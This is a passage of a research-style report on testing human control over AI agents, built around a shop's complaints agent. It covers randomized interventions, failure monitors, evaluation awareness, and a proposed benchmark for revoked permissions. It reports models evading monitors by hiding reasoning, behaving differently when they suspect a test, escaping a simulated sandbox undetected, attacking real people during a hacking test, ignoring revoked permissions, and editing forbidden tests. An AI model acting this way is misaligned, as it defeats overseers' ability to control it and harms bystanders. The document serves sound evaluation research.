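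The usual remedy is a matched run, which repeats the task without the intervention. This keeps the employee's choice of runs from affecting the comparison, but an agent seldom does exactly the same thing twice, so the two runs may have diverged before the intervention.

The results of even a clean comparison may not apply to a real shop, because most tests of control are staged and use a script in place of the owner. People who study agents' behaviour rely on such tests, but those who think control belongs to people and organisations doubt that the results carry over.

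### Random assignment at each decision

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomized when to intervene. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, the software recorded the history of the run and chose at random, with equal probability, whether a second model would review the call. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask for more information. Calls that weren't selected for review went ahead. In either case, the agent then continued its run.

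Calls are chosen for review by coin flip, regardless of how the run is going, so reviewed and unreviewed calls are alike on average beforehand. Any systematic difference in the results must come from the review. Each run also provides many comparisons.

The effect of intervening at one decision is

*b*(*h*; π) = E[*Y*(1; π) − *Y*(0; π) | *h*]

Here *h* is everything recorded before the decision, including the proposed call. *Y*(1; π) is the final outcome if a review takes place now and a rule π governs all later reviews. *Y*(0; π) is the outcome under the same rule without a review now. E is the average over runs with that history. Sawarni and colleagues use this to define three effects, or estimands, which they average over all decisions of a kind, such as all proposed order cancellations:

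| Effect | What it compares | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| **Blip with randomised continuation** | Reviewing or not reviewing this call, with coin tosses for all later calls | *b*(*h*; *g*), where *g* is the coin-tossing rule |
| **Blip with no-treatment continuation** | Reviewing or not reviewing this call, with no later reviews | *b*(*h*; π₀), where π₀ means never reviewing |
| **Policy gain** | Reviewing every call of one kind throughout the run, or never reviewing | *V*(π_*G*) − *V*(π₀), where *V* is the average outcome under a rule and π_*G* means reviewing only calls of kind *G* |

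The results can differ. Reviewing a cancellation may add little if the next call will probably be reviewed too, but a lot if this is the last chance to catch a mistake. An owner needs one of the blips to decide whether to make a single correction, and the policy gain to decide whether to adopt a standing rule.

The coin tosses directly measure the blip with randomised continuation. Measuring the other two effects directly requires runs that happen to follow a particular pattern, and such runs are rare. With ten more calls to come, the chance that none gets a review is 1 in 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate these effects with a statistical model, whose accuracy depends on its assumptions. To check the model, they ran each of nine review rules directly on customer-service tasks 456 times. Both methods showed a gain for all nine rules, and for eight the direct estimate fell inside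 the model's 95% interval.

In another experiment, with tasks on a simulated phone, reviewing calls to a tool that builds timestamps raised the agent's score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). For time and calculation tools as a whole, the gain was 1.8 points, and the interval included zero. An owner with little time could use such results to decide which calls to check, but the intervals aren't adjusted for the fact that the experiment covered 49 overlapping groups of calls. Even if reviews had no effect, two or three of the groups would be expected to have an interval that excludes zero.

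### Branching a single run

If testers can replay a run, they can split it into branches. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, did this mainly in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They replayed the agent's actions from a recorded run up to a chosen moment, checking that the simulation responded as before. They then ran three branches, in which the agent continued, an expert took over, or the run ended. Because the branches share the same past, only the choice at the split and chance can make them differ. Chance had little effect on which choice was best. This changed in 4.2% of cases when the researchers repeated the continued and expert branches five times for 72 of these moments.

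They used the branches to examine a common rule, which is to intervene when a run looks likely to fail. The rule relies on the failure risk, but the decision depends on the advantage of intervening:

Failure risk = Pr(*U*(continue) ≤ 0 | *h*)

Advantage of intervening = E[*U*(intervene) | *h*] − E[*U*(continue) | *h*]

*U* is the value of the result minus the costs, and quitting is worth zero. The failure risk describes only what happens if the agent continues, not whether anyone could do better. For example, two complaints could each have an 80% chance of going wrong. In the first, the agent can't find an order that an employee could find in a minute. In the second, the shop has lost the records, so nobody can settle the complaint. Interrupting is worthwhile in the first case, but in the second the agent should stop safely.

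Such pairs were common in the ALFWorld data. When the predicted failure risk was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the score so that a predicted 80% risk matches an 80% failure rate does not solve this, because it leaves the moments in the same order. A cut-off still cannot separate the moments when handing over is best from those when quitting is best.

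Training the monitor to predict the value of handing over, rather than the risk of failure, does help. With the same inputs and the same kind of model, a monitor trained to predict failure lost 0.51 units of value per decision compared with the best branch, while one trained to predict the value of handing over lost 0.09. The expert in these comparisons was close to ideal, so Zhang and colleagues also ran 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 taking over. A controller that relied on failure risk handed over 48% of runs and had a 37% success rate. A controller trained on the branches handed over 35% and had a 45% success rate. Handing over every run had a 40% success rate.

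The experiment does not show how much of this gain came from better handovers and how much from quitting at the right time. The agents were small, older models, and the benefit was slight on two sets of reasoning questions. Branching works only where testers can rewind the environment. Testers cannot unsend an e-mail to a real customer, so a branched test of the complaints agent would need a copy of the mail system.

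### The cost of intervening too often

Failure monitors can also look more useful than they are. They are often evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a monitor can do well just by identifying hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks fail 90% of the time and the other half 10%. A monitor that gives every run in the harder half the same high score, and every other run the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90, but its scores can't be used to pick out which runs of a given task need help.

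In *The Intervention Paradox* by Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 made some agents perform much worse. When the monitor predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required several steps of research, these interventions lowered one model's success rate from 64% to 38.5% or less, while another model's rate fell by at most about four percentage points.

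Interventions can rescue a run that would have failed, but they can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues express the balance as

Change in success = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

where *p* is the failure rate without interventions, *r* is the share of those failures that become successes, and *d* is the share of successes that become failures. Interventions help only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, *p* was about 0.89, *r* 0.12 and *d* 0.56. The threshold was therefore 0.82, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best-supported gain was 2.8 points. For an agent that usually succeeds, the same monitor would probably do harm.

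Because an agent's results vary by chance, the rates *r* and *d* alone do not show what the intervention rescued or ruined. If an agent has an 11% chance of success on every task and the intervention does nothing, comparing one run with the intervention to one without it would still give an *r* of 11% and a *d* of 89%. These cancel out in the formula, so the estimated change in success is still sound. Running the unchanged agent twice would show how often results change by chance.

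A test can also confuse the effect of an intervention's content with the effect of the interruption itself. Medical trials address this problem by giving some patients a placebo, and *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) did the same for agents. A Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent worked on 21 command-line tasks. At fixed points, such as after repeated errors or when the agent tried to finish, a controller could let it continue, advise it to investigate, recover or check its work, or end the run. The controllers were a set of fixed rules, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, and Jev 1.13, a cheap model built for such choices. The placebo acted at the same kinds of moments but chose at random, with frequencies taken from Jev's earlier choices.

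| Controller | Tasks passed | Cost relative to no controller | Requests to check work, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | 1.47 | 1.30 |
| Jev 1.13 | 73.0% | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Placebo | 71.4% | 0.98 | 0.33 |

All three informed controllers raised the cost, and none detectably raised the pass rate. Jev's judgment was better than chance, but the agent's work was correct 87% of the time when it asked to finish. Even among the runs Jev doubted most, 79% passed, so Jev's advice mostly led the agent to recheck correct work. No controller ended a hopeless run, the one action designed to save money. All 15 runs of one unsolved task continued until they hit a limit.

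Vats concludes that Jev's choices, rather than the act of intervening, added the cost. That conclusion is a little too strong. The placebo sent about a third fewer requests to check work than Jev did, so some of the difference in cost may come from how often each intervened. With only 21 tasks, the study could also have missed a ten-point rise or fall in the pass rate.

An intervention's side effects can determine whether supervision helps at all. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (Ziegler, 2026) shows this in a simulation where supervising software steers a hand-coded agent searching for a file and blocks actions that have already failed. Ziegler then added a side effect by having the software cause an artificial fault when it tightened its control. The software also recorded that fault as the agent's failure and blocked the agent from trying the action again.

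Without supervision, a persistent version of the agent succeeded in 31% of runs. With supervision that caused no faults, it succeeded in 88%. Success fell to 49% when a jump from normal to alert supervision had a 56% chance of causing a fault, and to 19% when the jump always caused one, which is worse than no supervision. Software that intervened less after causing faults brought success back to 40%. A smaller experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent followed the same pattern but had no unsupervised runs.

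Ziegler chose the size of the cost, and the software that backed off could identify which faults it had caused. The simulation therefore shows how supervision could defeat itself, but not how often real supervision does.

### Scripted owners and replayed runs

A scripted test fixes in advance when the owner intervenes and what she says. InterruptBench, for example, inserts its messages 60% of the way through a run. A real owner reacts to what she sees, and the effect of her intervention can depend on its timing. Sawarni and colleagues gave an agent coding tasks, some with contradictory tests, and at random moments added a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which was forbidden. The message raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between them is uncertain.

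Random timing removes the bias from letting the owner choose when to intervene, but it also includes many moments when no owner would step in. A tester could randomize only when there is a plausible reason to intervene, such as a reply that promises too much. Sawarni and colleagues suggest having a language model detect such moments. Scripted interventions still cannot replace trials with human overseers, who miss alerts and get tired.

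Testers can make the setting more realistic by starting from records of real use, as ShutdownMod does with developers' coding sessions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tested how well this approach predicts a model's behaviour. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. After the model's release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the real ones.

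For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparisons, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. The largest error was for misuse of a calculator tool, where the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. The large errors arose mainly because the test system, including its tools, did not behave like the real one.

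This seriously limits tests of agents, because agents depend on tools far more than chatbots do. The main comparison left out OpenAI's coding agent and covered only one reply per conversation. An owner who withdraws permission wants to know what the agent does over the next fifty steps, but a replayed record can supply only the steps before the intervention.

### Models that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, describes tests it ran on new models before their release. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

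Testers often look for such suspicions in the reasoning a model writes down, but this evidence is becoming less complete. The Chinese report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

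What a model does differently when it suspects a test matters more than how often it suspects one. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made. cheema (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure doesn't show the direction or size of the effect.

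In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, stating that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did. They performed better when told the correct purpose and worse when told a false one.

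These findings are compatible because peralice's line hinted at the test's purpose as well as mentioning a benchmark. They suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change a result in either direction, depending on what the model believes the testers want. For example, an agent that ignores a stop order may believe it is being tested for persistence.

Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence when the model appears to think that nothing is real. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked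 directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence.

Comparing runs with and without the intervention removes the effect of suspicion only if suspicion changes the agent's behaviour by the same amount in both. It may not, because the intervention can itself reveal that the run is a test. The recorded sessions in ShutdownMod looked much more like a test once the shutdown request appeared. A tester can check for this by randomising both the intervention and a statement about the purpose of the exercise. If the intervention has the same effect whatever the agent believes about the purpose, suspicion is less of a worry.

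### What the tests actually measure

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. The experiments on causation show how easily a test can measure something else. In Sawarni and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer could replace a bad tool call with a better one, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an expert finished the task. Both experiments measured the value of help. An owner who withdraws permission to send e-mail is restricting the agent, so the methods of these studies apply to tests of control better than their numerical results do.

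*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 19 studies of traits such as deception and self-preservation. Three reviewers rated each study on construct validity, content validity (whether it covers the whole trait) and external validity (whether the findings hold outside the experiment). No study had high external validity. The reviewers judged the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

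Their review covers models up to mid-2025, and some of its findings are out of date. It rated the evidence, on balance, as slightly against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of their own circumstances. The newer results on models' suspicion of tests suggest that they do have it.

A test of control has weaker construct validity if an agent can pass by refusing a harmful task instead of obeying the owner, as can happen in ControlBench. A test that includes only stop orders lacks content validity because it leaves out denials, restrictions and redirections.

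How well a test result applies outside the test depends on conditions that a headline can easily omit. In the UK institute's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model had its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. About 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. Neither percentage predicts how often the model would escape undetected in ordinary use.

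### When only a staged test is possible

Staged tests are the only source of evidence for some questions. If one run in 10,000 leads to an emergency, a company would need about a million runs to see 100. To learn what the stop order changed, it would then have to withhold the order in some randomly chosen emergencies, which no responsible owner would do. A tester can stage 100 emergencies in a day, give the stop order in half of them and reset everything afterwards.

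More realism can also be dangerous. The UK institute had given agents in its hacking tests internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and some agents used that access against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. Uuk and colleagues conclude that responsible research on the most dangerous traits may never reach high external validity. If so, requiring high external validity before acting on any result would mean ignoring the only evidence available.

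Staged tests are also better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If even one agent keeps working after a stop order, that proves it can happen, but seeing a hundred agents stop shows only that it is uncommon under those conditions.

Owners can test everyday interventions in real use. A shop can hold a random tenth of its agent's replies for review and compare the results with the rest. Testers can then repeat the intervention in a staged version of the shop and measure how much its effect differs from the real one. OpenAI has begun to track such differences between its safety tests and real use, according to Hsu and Arnesen. If the staged shop predicts the effects of ordinary reviews and restrictions well, testers have more reason to trust its results on emergencies, although an emergency may still differ in ways everyday cases do not reveal.

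## A test that measures enforcement and adaptation together

A single run in a staged version of the shop can show both whether a limit held and what the agent did next. Existing benchmarks and standards each cover part of this.

### The closest existing tests

Santos-Grueiro comes closest to measuring both together. Besides the experiment in which an owner withdrew an approval mid-task, he ran coding tasks that resemble the shop's situation. An agent fixed a bug, tested the fix and prepared to publish it, while the owner silently revoked permission to publish to the live system. The instructions named a separately approved staging system, a copy used for trials, as a fallback. With an enforced permission check, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. Without one, they published to the live system in all 12, and the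 code passed its tests in both conditions.

These results show whether an agent found a permitted way forward, but not what the owner lost when the plan changed. The only overhead Santos-Grueiro reports is the milliseconds the check adds.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes a benchmark with a test case almost identical to the shop's problem. The owner revokes permission while the agent's e-mail is on its way to the mail service, and the system passes only if no message leaves after the revocation. The benchmark would report task success and six other measures, including the time from the revocation to the last forbidden effect and the number of approval requests per completed task. Wei and Xiong have not yet run it. Its measures count forbidden effects but not blocked attempts, so an agent that obeys the revocation could get the same score as one that keeps trying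 to send the e-mail and is blocked.

The closest standard is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on controllability. It treats an AI system as controllable if the system can show its state to a controller and carry out instructions that change that state. The specification covers verification and validation, and it defines the cost of control as the resources spent and any side effects. It defines a safe state as one without unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it counts uncertain states as unsafe. By that definition, an agent has not stopped safely if nobody can tell whether a refund went through.

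But an agent that obeys every instruction and then writes useless drafts would still meet both of TS 8200's conditions. The specification is a general framework for automated AI systems and has no common set of tasks for comparing agents.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "control" differently, to mean steering a model by changing its internal activity, but one of its results is useful here. On a small model, a steering method scored slightly higher than an ordinary prompt on the agent's first decision (42.0% against 40.5%) but much lower on the follow-up (16.25% against 24.5%). A test of the complaints agent should likewise score the finished work, because a good first response to the owner's message may not lead to a good result.

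### Writing the tasks

Each task in the proposed test gives the agent twenty complaints to answer by e-mail. Partway through, the owner withdraws permission to send and asks for drafts of the remaining replies.

Before any system runs, the tester writes down the owner's intent. The agent must not send customers any new messages, whether by e-mail, through another agent or through the notes that customers can read on their order page. It may read orders, write drafts and ask the owner questions. An acceptable result is a usable draft for every remaining complaint, with correct facts and no promise beyond the shop's policy, plus an accurate list of the replies already sent. If these points weren't settled in advance, the tester might decide after seeing the results that a helpful note on an order page didn't count as a message.

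The tester then has a person or a script complete each task under the new limit, to confirm that it can be done without breaking the limit. Like Hossain and Mahmud, the tester also switches the limit off and checks that the forbidden action, here a message to a test customer, then takes effect.

In a quarter of the tasks, stopping is the only right response. For example, the owner might withdraw access to the order records along with permission to send, so the agent cannot write an honest draft.

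The agent's instructions should make clear that a justified stop counts as completing the task. *DMAIC-Bench* tested this instruction in a follow-up experiment with 16 pairs of tasks, each with one case for stopping and one for continuing. The instruction raised the average number of pairs that GPT-6 Astra handled correctly from 2.3 to 10.0. In the main experiment, however, 12 of 13 agents with the instruction still stopped in fewer than half of the cases that required it, so tasks of this kind can reveal a weakness that clear instructions do not remove.

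### Running the tasks

The software times each intervention at random, choosing among the points where an owner might plausibly step in. Some interventions should come after the agent asks to send a message but before the message goes out. Santos-Grueiro tested this gap in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. In 28 cases, an action lost its authorization while waiting to run, and LangChain ran it every time. A check added at the point of execution blocked all 28 actions. The model had no turn in which to react, so it had not disobeyed. The test's log should therefore show whether the agent had received the owner's message before it acted.

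Each run with an intervention has a matched run, in which the agent answers the same complaints with permission to send throughout. Matched runs can also expose faulty grading. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, software searched agents' final messages for words, including "recuse", that showed they had noticed a halt order. It wrongly flagged one of 20 runs without a halt order because the name of the test account, "recuse-demo", appeared in a list of running programs.

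The harness records every forbidden attempt, including those it blocks. The mail service, the order system and the test inboxes record every forbidden effect. The tester relies on these records, not on the agent's account of what it did. If the records show that a message went out but not whether it arrived, the tester follows Wei and Xiong's cautious rule and counts it as delivered. The log also separates runs that ran out of steps from other failures, following Bouke's reporting standard.

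### Grading the results and counting the cost

Software first rejects any run with a forbidden effect, however good the drafts are, and people grade the rest. Graders see the owner's written intent, the complaints and the agent's work in a common format and random order, but not the system's name, its cost or the number of blocked attempts. A model's writing style may still reveal its identity, so the tester should also ask graders to guess which system produced each result, and should report how often they were right.

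Tasks that call for a stop need two checks. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, combines an automatic check of the tool calls with a language model's judgement of the final response, because each can miss failures that the other catches. For example, the complaints agent could say it had stopped while a reply was still queued, or it could stop without telling the owner which complaints remained.

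Owner cost includes model charges, delay, lost work, repair and human attention in both failed and successful runs. The tester sets an hourly rate for staff time before the runs begin, and measures how long employees take to review and correct the drafts.

### Repeating some runs with human operators

In another 40 runs per system, employees watch the agent and decide when to step in and what to write. Each employee works with both systems, in random order, because a quick employee who used only one would make that system look better. The tester reports these runs separately from the scripted ones.

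The test should also count the employees' own mistakes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) has a suitable scoring rule, although its overseer is an AI model. The overseer may replace one irreversible action per run, and it loses credit if it lets a mistake through or makes an otherwise successful run fail. Applying this rule to an employee requires replaying the run without the intervention to see how it would have ended.

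### A reporting table for two invented systems

The figures in the following table are invented. Systems P and Q each consist of an agent and a boundary, the software that enforces the limit. Each run contains at most one forbidden attempt.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted runs with an intervention | 200 | 200 |
| Tester's own forbidden requests that got through | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
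| Forbidden attempts by the agent | 40 | 10 |
| Attempts that took effect | 0 | 2 |
| Boundary yield (95% upper limit) | 0% (7.2%) | 20% (51%) |
| Runs that used up their steps | 18 | 4 |
| **Accepted results** | **120** | **170** |
| Accepted where permitted work remained | 84 of 150 | 140 of 150 |
| Accepted where stopping was the only right answer | 36 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Accepted in matched runs without the intervention | 150 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
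| Accepted in runs with human operators | 22 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Owner cost per run | $4.80 | $2.20 |
| Part of that cost due to staff time | $3.50 | $1.40 |
| **Owner cost per accepted result** | **$8.00** | **$2.59** |

A real report would also name the model, the harness, their versions, the permissions and the date of the test.

P's 200 runs cost $960 in total and produced 120 accepted results, or $8.00 per accepted result. Q's runs cost $440 and produced 170, or about $2.59 per accepted result.

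A test of enforcement alone would favour P, whose boundary blocked all 40 forbidden attempts, while Q's let through two of ten. Q would do better on a test of adaptation alone, because its agent made a quarter as many forbidden attempts and produced 50 more accepted results, at about a third of the cost per result.

P's boundary stopped all 40 attempts, but its true yield could still be above zero. If attempts are independent, a boundary that let through 7.2% of them would have a 5% chance of stopping all 40, so the data are compatible with a yield as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. Since P's agent makes an attempt in 20% of runs, that yield would produce a forbidden effect in about 1.4% of runs, more than the 1% observed for Q.

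There is moderate evidence that P has the better boundary. A standard test comparing 0 of 40 with 2 of 10 gives a *p*-value of about 0.04. Comparing forbidden effects across all runs, 0 of 200 with 2 of 200, gives a *p*-value of about 0.5, so these results do not show that P's customers are less likely to receive a forbidden message.

### Why Q's agent must be tested behind P's boundary

The separate results for P and Q don't establish that combining Q's agent with P's boundary would be safe or produce good drafts, even though it seems the obvious solution. It seems so because multiplying Q's attempt rate of 5% by P's observed yield of 0% predicts no forbidden effects, and the owner might expect to keep Q's good drafts and low cost.

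The agents may try different routes. Suppose all 40 of P's attempts were ordinary e-mail requests, while Q's two successful attempts put messages in the notes on customers' order pages. The tester's 60 direct requests also used only e-mail, which is why Q's boundary blocked them all. The results then don't show whether P's boundary covers the notes.

A boundary can also affect how well an agent works. Santos-Grueiro describes a case in which five models each sent two changes to a support ticket in one message. The first change created a new version of the ticket, so the approval for the second no longer applied, and the boundary refused the second change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma reread the ticket and made the change under a fresh approval. Fable sent the request again and got a new approval. Sonnet stopped after rereading the ticket, and Qwen kept grouping its changes, so neither completed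 the second change.

A boundary may be stricter than the owner needs. The boundary in these tests tied each approval to the whole ticket, so it refused changes even when the only difference was in a field the agent had not read. P's poor results might come from a boundary like this rather than from its agent, in which case Q's agent would also do worse behind it. The wording of refusals also matters, as Ma and colleagues found when they varied it for a single model.

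The tester can separate these explanations by running all four combinations of agent and boundary. Two combinations already have results, so the other two take 400 more runs. If P's agent does much better behind Q's boundary, P's boundary is probably causing much of the trouble.

Even then, 200 runs of Q's agent behind P's boundary would produce only about ten attempts if the agent kept making them at the same rate, too few to judge the boundary. The tester should therefore also send forbidden requests directly through every known route, including the order notes.

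### Three ways to choose

The owner first rejects any system that might cause forbidden effects too often, then picks the one with the lowest cost from the rest. Suppose the owner requires 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of runs have a forbidden effect. P passes because its upper confidence limit is 1.5%, and Q fails because its limit is 3.1%. If the threshold were 5%, both would pass and the owner would pick Q because it costs less. If the owner required a boundary yield below 5%, neither would pass, because showing that takes at least 59 attempts even with a perfect record, and neither system has that many. The owner must fix the threshold before seeing the results, since they could otherwise choose one that favours the system they prefer.

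This rule prevents a system from making up for forbidden messages with more good drafts. But it treats a system just below the threshold very differently from one just above it, although the data may barely distinguish the two.

**A weighted score.** The owner puts a price on everything. If an accepted result is worth $10 and each forbidden message does *H* dollars of harm beyond the repair costs already counted, the net values of 200 runs are:

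P: 120 × $10 − $960 = $240

Q: 170 × $10 − $440 − 2*H* = $1,260 − 2*H*

P is the better choice only if *H* exceeds $510. A clumsy apology probably does less harm than that, but disclosing another customer's address could do far more.

The score is less precise than it looks because Q produced only two forbidden effects. The 95% interval for Q's true rate runs from about 0.24 to 7.1 per 200 runs, so even if P never lets a message through, the break-even value of *H* could be anywhere from about $140 to $4,200.

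With the **full profile**, the tester publishes the whole table and leaves the choice to the owner. This suits owners whose work differs from the test. P handled 72% of the stop-only tasks correctly and Q 60%, so P would produce more accepted results for an owner if more than about three quarters of their interventions called for a stop. But a profile does not rank the systems when each is better in some respects, and a seller can advertise the favourable rows and omit the rest.

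For limits that prevent serious or irreversible harm, the threshold is the best of the three rules, because cheaper drafts can't undo the disclosure of an address. A weighted score is reasonable when the harm is small, reversible and easy to value. In either case, the tester should publish the full profile so other owners can apply their own thresholds and weights.

An owner who rejects Q does not have to accept P. At $8.00 per accepted result, P is worth using only if a result is worth more than that and no other way of doing the work is cheaper. The shop should first test Q's agent behind P's boundary. At Q's present cost, 200 test runs would cost about $440. If the combination proved safe and kept Q's cost per result, the savings over P would cover the test after about 80 accepted results.
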